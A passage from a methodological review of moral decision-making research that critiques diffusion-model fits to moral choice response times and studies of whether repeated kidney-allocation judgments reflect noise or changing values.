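The faster half of players contributed less than the slower half when contributing was expensive, and more when it was cheap. The difference in the middle row was not significant. If generosity were simply the fast response, the faster half should have contributed more in every row. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, likewise found that people took longest over intermediate levels of cooperation, and attributed this to conflict between the options.

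Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, collected much more data from each person, with 300 students each making 240 choices between taking one sum of money for themselves and giving another sum to someone else. The average participant who saw plain amounts was indifferent when their own payment was about 47% of the other person's, for example €6.20 for themselves against €13.10 for the other. Witzig estimated each student's point of indifference and found that response times peaked around it. The paper shows this peak as a fitted curve but doesn't report how much of the variation in times it explains. Witzig also estimated the points of indifference from the same choices that were timed, although not from the times themselves.

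Students were also slowest near the threshold in a second task, which asked whether one number was more than half of another. That question has a correct answer and no moral content, so slower responses near indifference aren't by themselves a sign of moral conflict. In the altruism task, Witzig found no significant relation between how long students took and whether they kept the money.

Half of the students saw each payment as a sum to work out, such as €3.52 + €1.14 instead of €4.66. They took an average of 2.02 seconds to respond in the altruism task, compared with 1.33 seconds for the students who saw plain amounts, though the money at stake was the same. The arithmetic may have added time before the students began to weigh the options, or it may have made the evidence weaker and noisier while they weighed them. The two averages can't distinguish between these possibilities.

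## Do diffusion models fit moral response times, and what do their parameters show?

A diffusion model fitted to all of a person's choices and response times can in principle show whether slow answers come from reading, caution or close choices. Longer reading delays every answer, whereas a higher boundary, which is meant to represent caution, delays the slow answers most. Several research teams have fitted such models to moral choices, and the models reproduce the response times of whole groups fairly well. There is much less evidence that they reproduce each individual's times, or that parameters with names like "caution" measure what their names suggest.

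### Which moral choices have researchers modelled?

In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) showed people two pictures of social situations and asked which depicted the more severe moral violation. In other blocks, the same people judged which of the same pictures covered more of its grey background. Participants had rated every picture beforehand, and the researchers chose moral pairs whose ratings differed by 28, 20, 12 or 4 points out of 100. They compared four models, in which the drift was either fixed or proportional to the difference between the pictures, and the boundary was either constant or falling. The model with a proportional drift and a constant boundary performed best for both kinds of choice.

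In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* (Yu, Siegel and colleagues, 2021), participants made 48 choices between two options. One option always paid them more money but gave more painful electric shocks to a stranger in a nearby room, and the researchers carried out one choice for real at the end. After the first 48 choices, participants practised predicting the choices of a kind or a selfish peer, then faced the same 48 choices again. Six diffusion models treated the drift as a weighted sum of the differences in money and shocks. The models differed in whether the two weights and the starting bias could change after the practice, and the best one let all three change. The kind peer increased the weight on shocks, and the selfish peer increased the weight on money.

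Yu and colleagues compared the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which rises with poor fit and with model flexibility, so lower scores are better. Among participants with the kind peer, letting both weights change lowered the DIC from 12,676 to 12,448. Letting the starting bias change as well lowered it by only another 23 points, to 12,425.

Participants in *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution* (Andrejević, White and colleagues, 2022) judged other people's generosity. They saw how much of $10 someone had given away and rated the act as very bad, bad, good or very good. The researchers reduced these ratings to bad or good for the model. On half the trials, participants knew they would next learn how generous the recipient had been in the past, and could then judge again. The abstract gives a sample of 122, but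 the final samples in the two experiments were 55 and 57.

Andrejević and colleagues' preferred model had a separate drift for each offer and a separate boundary for trials on which more information was coming. In the first experiment, its DIC was 13,396, compared with 29,570 for a model without these differences (lower is better). The simpler model was easy to beat, because it used the same drift for judging someone who kept all $10 as for judging someone who gave it all away.

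In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) studied conflicts between values. They used moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to at least five intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants answered quick questions such as whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous, and also completed a questionnaire that was used to rank the five concerns for each person. The drift was higher when the two concerns in a question were further apart in that person's ranking. It also tended to be higher near the top of the ranking, so evidence usually accumulated faster in choices between a person's first and second concerns than between their second and third. The paper reports results for the best-fitting model that was compatible with the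 hypotheses, but not for the models it outperformed.

Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues applied a diffusion model to the Moral Machine in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*. The model's drift is a weighted sum of abstract moral dimensions, with weights that differ between people.

| Study | People | Moral choices per person | Diffusion models compared | How the researchers fitted individuals |
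|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 68 | 96 | 6 | Together with their group |
| Andrejević and colleagues | 55 and 57 | 242 | 2 | Together with their group |
| Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues | 75 | 160 | Not stated | Together with their group |
| Zhu and colleagues | 53 | 160 | 4 | Separately |
| Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues | 500 | 13 | Not stated | Together with their group |

None of the first four studies compared the diffusion model with a different kind of response-time model. Their comparisons therefore show which diffusion model did best, but only the checks of fit can show whether that model describes the data well.

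Zhu and colleagues' comparison is also weaker evidence against falling boundaries than it appears. They tested only one form, an exponential decline, and seem to have put the boundary's height at the moment of choice into the formula for a constant boundary. That formula doesn't give the exact probability for a falling boundary, because whether the evidence is still between the boundaries at that moment depends on how far apart they were earlier. Participants also had only 3 seconds to answer, so a slow decline had little time to show.

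### How well do the models reproduce a group's times?

All four studies included posterior predictive checks of response times as well as choices. For Yu and colleagues' model, the observed share of harmful choices and the average and spread of response times for each kind of choice fell within the model's 95% intervals. Andrejević and colleagues' model reproduced how often participants called each offer good and how response times varied from offer to offer.

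The clearest exception was the equal split. Participants judged a $5 offer faster than offers just above or below it, and the model's drift for $5 was not high enough to explain this. Andrejević and colleagues suggest that equality serves as an anchor that makes the case easy. A participant who recognises an equal split and applies a rule may not need to weigh anything. The diffusion model would then be the wrong description of that judgement, even if it suits the others.

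Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues published the most detailed check. The table shows some of their figures, in seconds. The 10% point is the time by which participants had given a tenth of the answers.

| Answer and point in the distribution | Observed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked concern, 10% | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Higher-ranked concern, 50% | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| Higher-ranked concern, 90% | 4.35 | 4.15 |
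| Lower-ranked concern, 10% | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| Lower-ranked concern, 50% | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| Lower-ranked concern, 90% | 4.82 | 4.17 |

The paper calls the model "extremely accurate" because every observed figure fell within the 95% interval of the simulations. But those intervals were wide. For the last row, the simulated values had a standard deviation of 1.75 seconds, so even a large error would have fallen within the interval. The model matches the middle of the distribution but understates the spread, since people's fast answers were faster than the simulated ones and their slow answers were slower. The largest error is for slow choices of the lower-ranked concern. Random variation between trials in drift or reading time could produce both patterns, but the fitted model included neither.

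### Does the same model fit each person?

A model can match a group's response times while fitting many of its members badly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in a combined calibration curve. Fitting people together with their group also makes unusual people look more typical than they are, as in the hierarchical model of choices.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing individuals. They fitted the model to each person's moral choices separately, simulated new data from the fitted parameters, and refitted the model to check whether the estimates matched. The original and recovered estimates correlated at 0.89 for drift scale, 0.83 for the boundary and 0.99 for non-decision time. If people decide as the model assumes, about 160 choices are therefore enough to rank them fairly well on these parameters.

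Parameter recovery can't show that diffusion models fit moral response times, because the simulated data come from the model itself. Zhu and colleagues' check against real data compares the group's average accuracy and average response time at each of the four levels of difficulty. These averages would not reveal a person whose response times had a different distribution from the one the model predicts. A stricter check would compare each person's fast, middling and slow times with simulations from that person's own parameters. This would be difficult even with 160 choices per person, because each level of difficulty has only about 40, and the slowest tenth of those is four answers.

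The Moral Machine model can reveal very little about individuals from 13 decisions per person. The one-page abstract reports that the model "successfully predicts reaction times and choices", but it gives no measure of fit and no parameter values. Suppose someone with participant 14's drift of 0.5 and boundary of 2 faces 13 equally difficult dilemmas. Their single decision times would have a standard deviation of 2.3 seconds, so the average would have a standard error of about 0.65 seconds. Raising the boundary by a fifth, to 2.4, would increase the expected average from 3.0 to 4.0 seconds, a difference of only one and a half standard errors. In practice, estimation is harder because the dilemmas differ and the researcher must also estimate the person's moral weights and reading time. Any individual estimates would depend heavily on the other 499 respondents.

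### Is the boundary a measure of caution?

Researchers can test whether a parameter measures what it is named after by changing that thing and checking whether only that parameter changes. This has worked in simple perceptual tasks. *Modeling violations of the race model inequality in bimodal paradigms* reviews four studies that varied difficulty, caution or the time needed to respond, and concludes that these correspond to drift, boundary and non-decision time, respectively. In one study, the experimenters made two colours harder to tell apart in one condition and told participants to avoid mistakes in another.

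Andrejević and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiments on moral judgement. Expecting more information slowed the first judgement by 23 milliseconds when trials with and without that expectation were mixed, and by 138 milliseconds when they came in separate blocks. In the fitted model, this slowing came from a higher boundary, with a probability of 91% in the first experiment and over 99% in the second. Caution is a natural explanation, since participants knew they might soon want to change their minds.

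However, the boundary was the only parameter in the main model that could differ between the two kinds of trial. If participants had started deciding later, perhaps because they were thinking about the information to come, the delay would have appeared in the model as greater caution. Average judgements were almost identical in the two conditions, which is consistent with either explanation because a small increase in the boundary would hardly change them. Letting non-decision time differ as well would have given a fairer test.

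Yu and colleagues' result has the same weakness. Participants answered faster in the second round, and the fitted boundary was lower. But the model held non-decision time constant across rounds, even though the second round repeated the same 48 choices in a layout participants already knew. Faster reading would therefore look like less caution. A separate model that Yu and colleagues fitted to the choices alone showed no significant change in consistency. A lower boundary would normally make choices less consistent, so either the stronger weights on money and shocks offset this effect or the boundary fell less than estimated.

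In Zhu and colleagues' study, people with a high boundary for moral choices also tended to have a high boundary for judgements of area, with a correlation of 0.54. The correlation between tasks was 0.45 for the scale of the drift and 0.68 for non-decision time. The researchers fitted the two tasks separately, so the fitting method didn't create these correlations. The boundary therefore seems to reflect something stable about how a person decides. This could reasonably be caution, but the correlation alone isn't enough to establish that.

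Brain scans of the same participants showed no region that responded significantly to the difficulty of both moral and perceptual choices. One equation can thus describe both kinds of choice even though the brain handles them differently. A parameter is named for its role in the equation and need not correspond to a single process in the brain.

### What does a starting bias mean?

In both of Andrejević and colleagues' experiments, the evidence started closer to "good" than to "bad". They interpret this as caution about blaming people, but add that participants may have expected others to behave well. Each experiment has a single estimate of the starting point, which doesn't depend on the offer, so a stingy offer can't have caused the bias. The bias slows "bad" judgements whatever the offer.

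In the model, a second reason participants were slower to judge low offers is that the drift towards "bad" for offers of $0 to $4 was weaker than the drift towards "good" for offers of $6 to $10. Andrejević and colleagues take this to mean that people process negative information more slowly. But the drift could also have been weaker because participants thought giving away $2 of $10 was only mildly bad, and giving away $8 was very good. The researchers found the same result when they left out offers from $3 to $7. So the difference can't be explained just by $3 and $4 seeming neutral, but participants may still have judged selfishness less severely than they praised generosity.

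Yu and colleagues also found that after participants predicted the selfish peer's choices, their starting bias shifted towards the harmful option. The researchers consider this a possible sign of imitation. But the harmful option appeared on a random side of the screen, so participants couldn't have leaned towards it before reading at least some of the numbers. A quick first impression, such as noticing which side offered more money, would explain the result better. In Andrejević and colleagues' task, each participant's "good" and "bad" buttons stayed in the same place throughout, so participants could lean towards "good" before the offer appeared.

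The evidence for a bias can also be very weak. In *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked 30 students to classify words such as "loyalty" and "betrayal" as moral or immoral. They report that a model with a starting bias outperformed one without, but its DIC was −6,521.1, against −6,522.1 for the model without the bias. Lower is better, so the comparison slightly favours the model without the bias, though a difference of one point is negligible. Yu and colleagues counted only differences of more than ten.

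### Who decides which answer is correct?

In perceptual experiments, researchers often label the two boundaries "correct" and "incorrect". Yu and colleagues instead labelled them "harmful" and "helpful", and Andrejević and colleagues used "good" and "bad". Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues did score moral answers as correct or incorrect, counting an answer as correct if it favoured the concern that ranked higher in the participant's questionnaire. By that standard, participants were correct only 64% of the time.

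Many of the other 36% were probably not mistakes. Someone may value care above loyalty in general and still think it better to put family first than to protect defenceless animals. The rankings were also uncertain, because the questionnaire's internal consistency was only 0.38 for care and 0.55 for fairness. Internal consistency measures how well the items in a scale agree, and normally runs from 0 to 1.

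Mistakes in the answer key distort the other parameters too. Suppose participant 14 has a boundary of 2 and a drift of 1 towards the preferred option in every pair, but the questionnaire has ranked the two concerns the wrong way round in a quarter of the pairs. The participant chooses the preferred option 98% of the time, in 1.9 seconds on average, but scores only 74% "correct". A single diffusion model that matched this score and average time would have a drift of 0.36, which would make the participant's strong, consistent preferences look weak, and a boundary of 1.45, which would make the participant seem to decide carelessly.

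Zhu and colleagues used a better standard, the participant's own earlier rating of each picture, but the hardest moral pairs differed by only 4 points, a single step on the rating slider. Someone who chose the "wrong" picture may have changed their mind, or may have been one step off when rating it. For judgements of area, the researchers could check the answer by measuring the pictures. Rating errors would therefore weaken the estimated drift for moral choices more than for perceptual ones, which makes the two estimates hard to compare directly.

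Researchers can also impose a shared standard before fitting a model, through the data they exclude. Lin and colleagues removed the answers that contradicted their own classification of the words, about 6% of the moral judgements. Those answers are useful for fitting a diffusion model, because how often people go against the evidence helps to distinguish a strong drift from a high boundary. Andrejević and colleagues excluded 11 people from the first experiment and 10 from the second because their approval didn't rise strongly enough with the amount given. These exclusions were planned in advance and made sense for a model that treats the same offer as similar evidence for everyone, but they removed the people whose values differed most from the majority's.

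Researchers don't need an answer key if they label the boundaries by option and estimate the person's utilities from the same data, as in the kidney task. Even then, the drift may reflect more than moral value. *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions with mouse tracking* describes an experiment in which 34 people could earn more by giving someone a wrong answer. In all seven of its diffusion models, the drift depended on the reward and on how often the participant had already chosen each answer. Part of the drift could therefore come from habit or a wish to be consistent.

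### Reading time in long dilemmas

Experiments support the idea that non-decision time includes the time taken to respond. *The diffusion model visualizer* reports that estimated non-decision time increased when participants had to press a key three times instead of once, and that switching from key presses to eye movements or a touchscreen affected non-decision time and its variability but no other parameter.

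Some evidence from moral tasks suggests that non-decision time also includes reading time. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues estimated a non-decision time of 1.00 seconds for descriptions of actions, such as "cheat to get ahead", and 0.79 seconds for traits, such as "cruel". The extra fifth of a second is a plausible time for reading a few more words. But reading speed and thinking speed may be hard to separate. *Motor speed does not impact the drift rate* reports that people with a higher drift rate tended to have a shorter non-decision time, perhaps because those who take in information quickly also weigh it quickly.

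Most published fits come from tasks with very little to read. Zhu and colleagues' participants already knew the pictures, Andrejević and colleagues' participants read a single number, and both groups had 3 seconds to answer. A trolley dilemma can take a paragraph to describe, and some people will reread it while others skim. The decision itself can also be slow, and its speed can depend on the answer. In *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, participants took 6.6 seconds on average to approve of doing harm and 2.9 seconds to reject it.

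A diffusion model with a constant non-decision time can't account for variation in reading time. The constant has to be shorter than the person's fastest response, so one skimmed dilemma limits it for all the others, and the model treats any reading time beyond the constant as deliberation. Suppose a participant has a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2, and takes 20 seconds on average to read a dilemma, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. A model that matched the participant's choice probabilities and the mean and variance of their response times would have a drift of 0.39, a boundary of 2.55 and a non-decision time of 18.1 seconds. It would overestimate the participant's caution, which the boundary measures, by more than a quarter, and would count almost two seconds of reading as deliberation.

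Researchers can let non-decision time vary between trials. *dynConfiR*, a software package for fitting such models, draws it from a uniform distribution, though its description notes that a number of studies keep it constant. A uniform distribution may suit small differences in how fast people press a key, but it poorly describes reading times when someone usually reads a dilemma once and occasionally rereads it from the beginning.

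Starting the clock after people have finished reading removes most of this variation. But if they decide while reading, the recorded time may be little more than the time it takes to press a button. Cohen and Quinlan's design avoided both problems by hiding the victims' identities until participants had read everything else. The kidney task can't separate reading from deciding in this way, because participants weigh the same values they read.

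## Are changed answers to the same moral question random noise?

Both standard models assume that a person's utilities are fixed and that changed answers are random noise. Researchers can test this by asking people the same question many times. If the assumption is right, people should change their answers most often when the two options have nearly equal utility, and they should be as likely to change an answer after ten minutes as after ten days. Weights fitted to a person's answers on Monday should differ from those fitted to their answers on Thursday only through sampling error.

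### How often do answers change?

Boerstler and colleagues showed each of their six repeated questions once per session in the smaller study (19 people analysed) and twice per session in the larger one. They measured response stability, the share of showings on which a person gave their own more frequent answer. In the larger study, it averaged at least 99% for the three uncontroversial questions. The figures for the three contested questions are in the table. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

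| Contested pair (years of life gained) | Average stability | Equivalent utility gap | Mean time, usual answer | Mean time, other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 against 20 | 85.8% | 1.80 | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
| 10 against 20 | 86.4% | 1.85 | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| 5 against 10 | 87.9% | 1.98 | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

The third column is the log-odds of the usual answer. For a stability of 86%, this is the natural logarithm of 0.86/0.14, or about 1.8. For a stability of 99%, it is about 4.6.

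Few participants were near these averages. On the pair with 10 against 20 years gained, 15 of the fifty-odd participants gave the same answer every time, and four had stabilities below 60%. If everybody had a gap of 1.85, fewer than eight would have been perfectly consistent and almost nobody would have been below 60%. The two models can easily account for this variation because each person has their own utilities, so a pair that is close for one participant may be easy for another.

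Someone with a stability of 86% still gives different answers on 24% of pairs of showings (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). This matters when comparing these results with studies that asked each question only two or three times. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had people judge the same sacrificial dilemmas, such as trolley problems, three times at intervals of 6 to 8 days. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% of those participants changed their answer on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

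### Do close calls change most?

Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's fitted weights to calculate the utility gap for the repeated pairs. On the contested pairs, stability rose with the gap, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean that stability and gap rank the cases identically). Both models predict this, but part of the correlation comes from how the weights were fitted, because about a fifth of the answers used to fit them were answers to the repeated pairs. Always picking the same patient in one of those pairs increases its fitted gap, while wavering pulls the gap towards zero.

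Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. They ran up to five sessions on kidney allocation with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session had 60 questions about patients described by eight features, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and participants went against their usual answer on 6% to 20% of showings, depending on the pair. To avoid the problem, the researchers estimated each person's weights only from the other pairs. Answers were still more stable when the gap was larger, by about 4 percentage points for each extra point of gap.

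However, the relation between stability and gap is looser than the models imply. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two over all six repeated pairs, and it predicts 86% stability at a gap of zero. A person who was truly torn would average only about 60% over ten to twenty showings. Some of the discrepancy must come from fitting a straight line to a relation that levels off near 100%, and some from errors in the weights, since many people with a fitted gap of zero will have a real preference. The weighted sum may also omit whatever decides these people's answers, such as a threshold for waiting time.

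Two simpler explanations, carelessness and the amount of information to compare, fit the results poorly. Boerstler and colleagues found 93.1% stability over all repeated pairs and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. If most changes were careless slips, leaving out the quick answers should have raised stability. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, so people had as much to compare as in the contested pairs, but its stability was 99%.

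Results from other kinds of question are mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI-written answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, but only 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had first called it slightly better. *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (2022), a blog post about the trolley research, reports that judgements of sacrificial dilemmas were not noticeably less stable than other moral judgements, although philosophers designed those dilemmas to be difficult. This doesn't directly contradict the kidney results, because a dilemma that is hard in general may still be easy for a particular person.

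### What does "not just random noise" mean?

Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability in people's answers is not just "random noise" because it is related to how they decide. Participants changed their answers more often when the two options were close for them, when they took longer on average, and when their fitted model spread importance over more features.

This rules out noise in which people slip at the same rate on every question, but neither standard model assumes that kind of noise. Both predict more reversals on close pairs, so an association with difficulty supports them. The association with response time also fits the diffusion model, because people take longer to answer close pairs.

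Noise can create the association with the number of features, even though it looks more like a psychological finding. Keswani and colleagues measured the spread of importance with entropy, which is 0 if a single feature decides everything and about 2.1 if all eight count equally. Suppose two participants care about only one feature. One picks the patient they favour in 90% of random pairs, and the other does so in 70%. A model fitted to 60 answers will give the seven irrelevant features some weight by chance, and relatively more for the noisier participant. By a rough calculation, the fitted entropies would be about 1.2 and 1.6, although the true value for both is 0.

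"Noise" in these models also covers several states of mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant who is indifferent between two patients may pick A one day and B the next while following the same decision strategy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss the same ambiguity in people's ratings of AI answers. They argue that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, models of this kind can't distinguish between a real but weak preference, no view at all from someone who answers because the survey requires it, and a response to the wording or order of the options. Effects of wording or order are the easiest to test for, and both kidney studies randomised the order of the patients and features. A weak preference and the lack of any view can produce identical choices on a repeated pair.

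### Why were the unusual answers slower?

On all three contested pairs in the table, answers against a person's usual choice took longer, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6 for the usual choice. The basic diffusion model predicts no such difference for one person answering one question, so this might seem to count against it.

But Boerstler and colleagues pooled the answers of everyone who saw the pair, and pooling alone can produce the difference. Suppose two participants, both with a boundary of 2, each see a pair twenty times. One has a gap of 4, and so gives about 19.6 usual answers and 0.4 unusual ones, with both kinds averaging 1.9 seconds. The other has a gap of 1, and so gives 14.6 usual answers and 5.4 unusual ones, with both kinds averaging 3.7 seconds. In the pooled data, usual answers average 2.7 seconds and unusual ones 3.6, because nearly all the unusual answers come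 from the slower person.

In the kidney data, participants who were slower on a contested pair also tended to answer it less consistently, although the correlation was weak (−0.16, p = 0.05). The largest difference, 4.6 seconds, is harder to explain by pooling. With a boundary of 2, mean decision times never exceed 4 seconds, so some participants would need a much higher boundary.

A drift that varies from one showing to the next would make unusual answers slower within a single person, as it does in Ratcliff's version of the model. A real change of mind could have the same effect, because people usually speed up with practice. A participant who favoured Patient B for the first two days and Patient A for the next eight would have given most of the B answers while still new to the task, so those answers would tend to be slower. To separate these explanations, a researcher would compare usual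 and unusual answers within each person and allow for the session in which they occurred. Boerstler and colleagues report only the pooled comparison.

### Telling an error from a change of mind

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed a more direct test for choices between gambles. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a short session but may change between sessions. If each answer has probability e of being an error, two answers to the same question in one session disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% produces disagreement 18% of the time. More disagreement than this between sessions suggests that the person's true preference changed.

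Participant 14, who picks Patient A with probability 0.881 every time, would contradict themselves on 21% of pairs of showings, whether in one session or across two weeks. A participant who truly favours A in nine sessions and B in the tenth, and makes an error on 2.4% of showings, would also pick A 88% of the time overall, so their response stability would be about the same. But they would contradict themselves on only 5% of pairs within a session, and on 23% of pairs from different sessions.

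Birnbaum gave 22 people each problem twice in each of 30 sessions. Of these, 21 reversed their answers more often between sessions that were further apart, and the trend was significant for 15. Fixed preferences with independent errors can't explain this trend. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe similar results from earlier experiments and suggest that the weights people use drift gradually. Some researchers dispute Birnbaum's methods, particularly his reanalysis of their data, and he rejects their objections.

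The larger study by Boerstler and colleagues and the study by Keswani and colleagues both showed each repeated pair twice per session, so either could support this test for moral choices. Neither paper reports the comparison, but Keswani and colleagues have published their data. Their 404 participants each completed at least three sessions with six repeated pairs, giving more than 7,000 cases where someone saw the same pair twice in one session. That is plenty for testing the whole group but much less useful for testing individuals, since each person contributes at most 30 cases and accurate analysis of one person needs a large sample, according to *Individual True and Error Model* (2020). Memory is another difficulty, because participants who recognise a pair from ten minutes earlier and repeat their answer will show too few reversals within sessions, which would make it look as if they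 had changed their minds between sessions.

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that people changing their minds did not easily explain their changed judgements on trolley-like dilemmas and two moral questionnaires.

### How much drift would 60 choices produce by chance?

Repeated pairs are only a small part of each session. Both teams also fitted a separate model to each whole session and compared the models' predictions on pairs of patients. If someone's weights change between sessions, the predictions should differ.

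Two models fitted to separate sets of 60 answers from the same person will disagree even if the person's weights don't change, because 60 noisy answers determine eight weights only roughly. The table shows roughly how much they will disagree. Its figures come from the standard large-sample formula for errors in the weights of a Bradley-Terry model, assuming that the eight feature differences are independent and normally distributed and that the person's weights and noise are constant.

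| Random pairs on which the person picks the patient they favour | Random pairs on which the two session models disagree |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 84% | 14% |
| 78% | 18% |
| 70% | 25% |

So a person whose values never change can easily appear to change their mind about one pair of patients in seven. The real figures are probably higher, because the formula underestimates disagreement when there are so few answers. It would predict almost no disagreement for a participant who made no errors. But when Boerstler and colleagues tested an artificial participant who always applied the same rule in the same order, logistic regressions fitted to different sessions agreed on only 89.3% of pairs.

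Average agreement between sessions was 82.7% for the real participants. With random forests, it was 79.6% for real participants and 88.6% for the artificial one. Boerstler and colleagues infer from the shortfall that participants change their decision-making model from session to session, but the comparison doesn't show this because the artificial participant had no noise. According to both models, real people contradict themselves even when their values are fixed, and this alone would make their session models less alike. A fair benchmark would be an artificial participant with constant weights and a realistic amount of noise. The researcher could fit one set of weights to all of a person's sessions, simulate ten new sessions from it, fit a model to each and measure how well those models agree.

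Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another (82.7% against 77.7%). These figures understate the difference, because the comparison between people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which had up to ten times as many answers and so much less random error.

### Do the weights drift with time?

Sampling error can't explain a trend over time. If the weights and noise stayed constant, models from Monday and Tuesday should agree no better than models from Monday and the following Friday, however imprecise each one is. Keswani and colleagues tested this with a measure of agreement that is 1 when two models always make the same prediction and about 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew (Spearman correlation −0.12, p < 0.001).

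This is the best evidence in either study against fixed values, but the effect is small. The time between sessions accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the ranks. Errors in the session models will have weakened the correlation, so the underlying trend could be stronger. But each participant contributes several pairs of sessions, which are not independent, and the longest intervals come disproportionately from people who attended more sessions or took longer breaks.

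The trend could also appear without continuing drift in the weights. Suppose participants are still learning the task in session 1 and never change after that. Every pair of sessions that includes session 1 would show low agreement, and the sessions in those pairs are, on average, further apart in time than those in other pairs. Agreement would therefore correlate negatively with the time between sessions, even though nothing changed after the first day.

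### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both response stability and agreement between session models. They proposed a different mechanism of change for most of the groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Proposed change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relying more on the most important feature |
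| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more even starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, with many features in use throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large shifts in which features matter |

Splitting participants at the median classes about half of them as unstable, however stable the sample is. The measure for session models adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so someone with three sessions would tend to score lower than someone with five unless the researchers adjusted for attendance.

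Most people were either stable on both measures or unstable on both, and the correlation between the measures was 0.65. Changing values could cause this, but so could noise, since the previous table shows that noisier people have less consistent session models even if their values are fixed. The 153 people in the last row might be the noisiest. They also answered faster than the group in the row above, as a diffusion model would predict for people with a lower boundary.

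The evidence for large shifts in that group is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues measured the shift by squaring the change in each feature's importance from one session to the next and adding up the squares since session 1. This total can only rise, so its strong correlation with session number (0.74) would have been positive for anyone. The total would rise fastest for people whose fitted weights contain the most random error.

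The change in the two groups with stable answers is harder to dismiss. The entropy of their models fell from session to session (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19), whereas constant weights and constant noise would produce no trend. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants either got tired and concentrated on what mattered most to them, or formed clearer preferences with practice. A third possibility is that their values stayed the same and their answers became less noisy. With fewer errors, the models would put less accidental weight on features the participants ignore, and this alone would lower the entropy.

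### Predictions that get worse

Models also predicted some groups' choices better than others'. A Bradley-Terry model with a neural network as its scoring function had an error rate on held-out answers that was 0.16 higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both, and 0.11 higher than for the two mixed groups.

People who answer the same question inconsistently are harder to predict whether or not their values change, because even the best fixed prediction is wrong whenever they depart from their usual answer. If one group gave its usual answers 95% of the time and another 79%, a perfect model of fixed values would still have an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the second group. This difference in consistency is a good reason to expect worse predictions for unstable people, but it doesn't explain why they are unstable.

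Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on all the later ones. If the noise were constant, the error rate would stay level. In the least stable group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was significant for models trained on sessions 1, 3 and 4, but not quite for session 2 (p = 0.06). For models trained on session 1, their regression implies an increase from about 27% at the tenth question after training to 31% at the 240th, four sessions later. The increase was about half as large in the most stable group.

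Drifting values could explain that, but the models trained on session 4 suggest another cause. They could be tested only on session 5, and a session took about 22 minutes. Within that one session, the regression implies an increase from about 25% at the tenth question to 29% at the sixtieth, as large as the increase over four sessions. People's views on who deserves a kidney are unlikely to have changed that much in 22 minutes. More likely, they got tired or bored and answered less carefully.

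Researchers could separate the two explanations by fitting two versions of the model to the data they already have. In the first, only the overall size of the weights could differ between sessions, which allows for tiredness and practice. In the second, the ratios between the weights could differ too, so a dependent could be worth five years of life on Monday and two on Thursday. If the second version predicted held-out answers better, that would be evidence that people's trade-offs had changed, and a developer would then have to decide which of a person's values to follow.

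## Can one scale of moral priority describe a person's choices?

Even a person whose values never change might not have a single scale of moral priority. Both standard models assume that each patient has one utility, regardless of which patient they are compared with. Someone who compares patients feature by feature, or who holds values they can't combine, could make choices that violate that assumption.

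### Rules that people describe

In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation, each of the twenty participants discussed three pairs of patients. The interviewers built the first pair around two features the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' contested questions, and split the participants 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. The table lists some of the rules participants described.

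| Reported rule | Participants | Can redefined features capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Count only whether a patient has any dependents | 3 | Yes, with a yes-or-no feature |
| Count child dependents only if they, or the patient, are young | 2 | Yes, with a feature that combines the two |
| Ignore small differences between the patients | 7 | No |
| Give a patient a point for each favourable feature | 4 | Only in some cases |
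| Give waiting time more weight when the patients are otherwise similar | 1 | No |
| Change one's mind about a feature during the task | 4 | Only with separate weights before and after |

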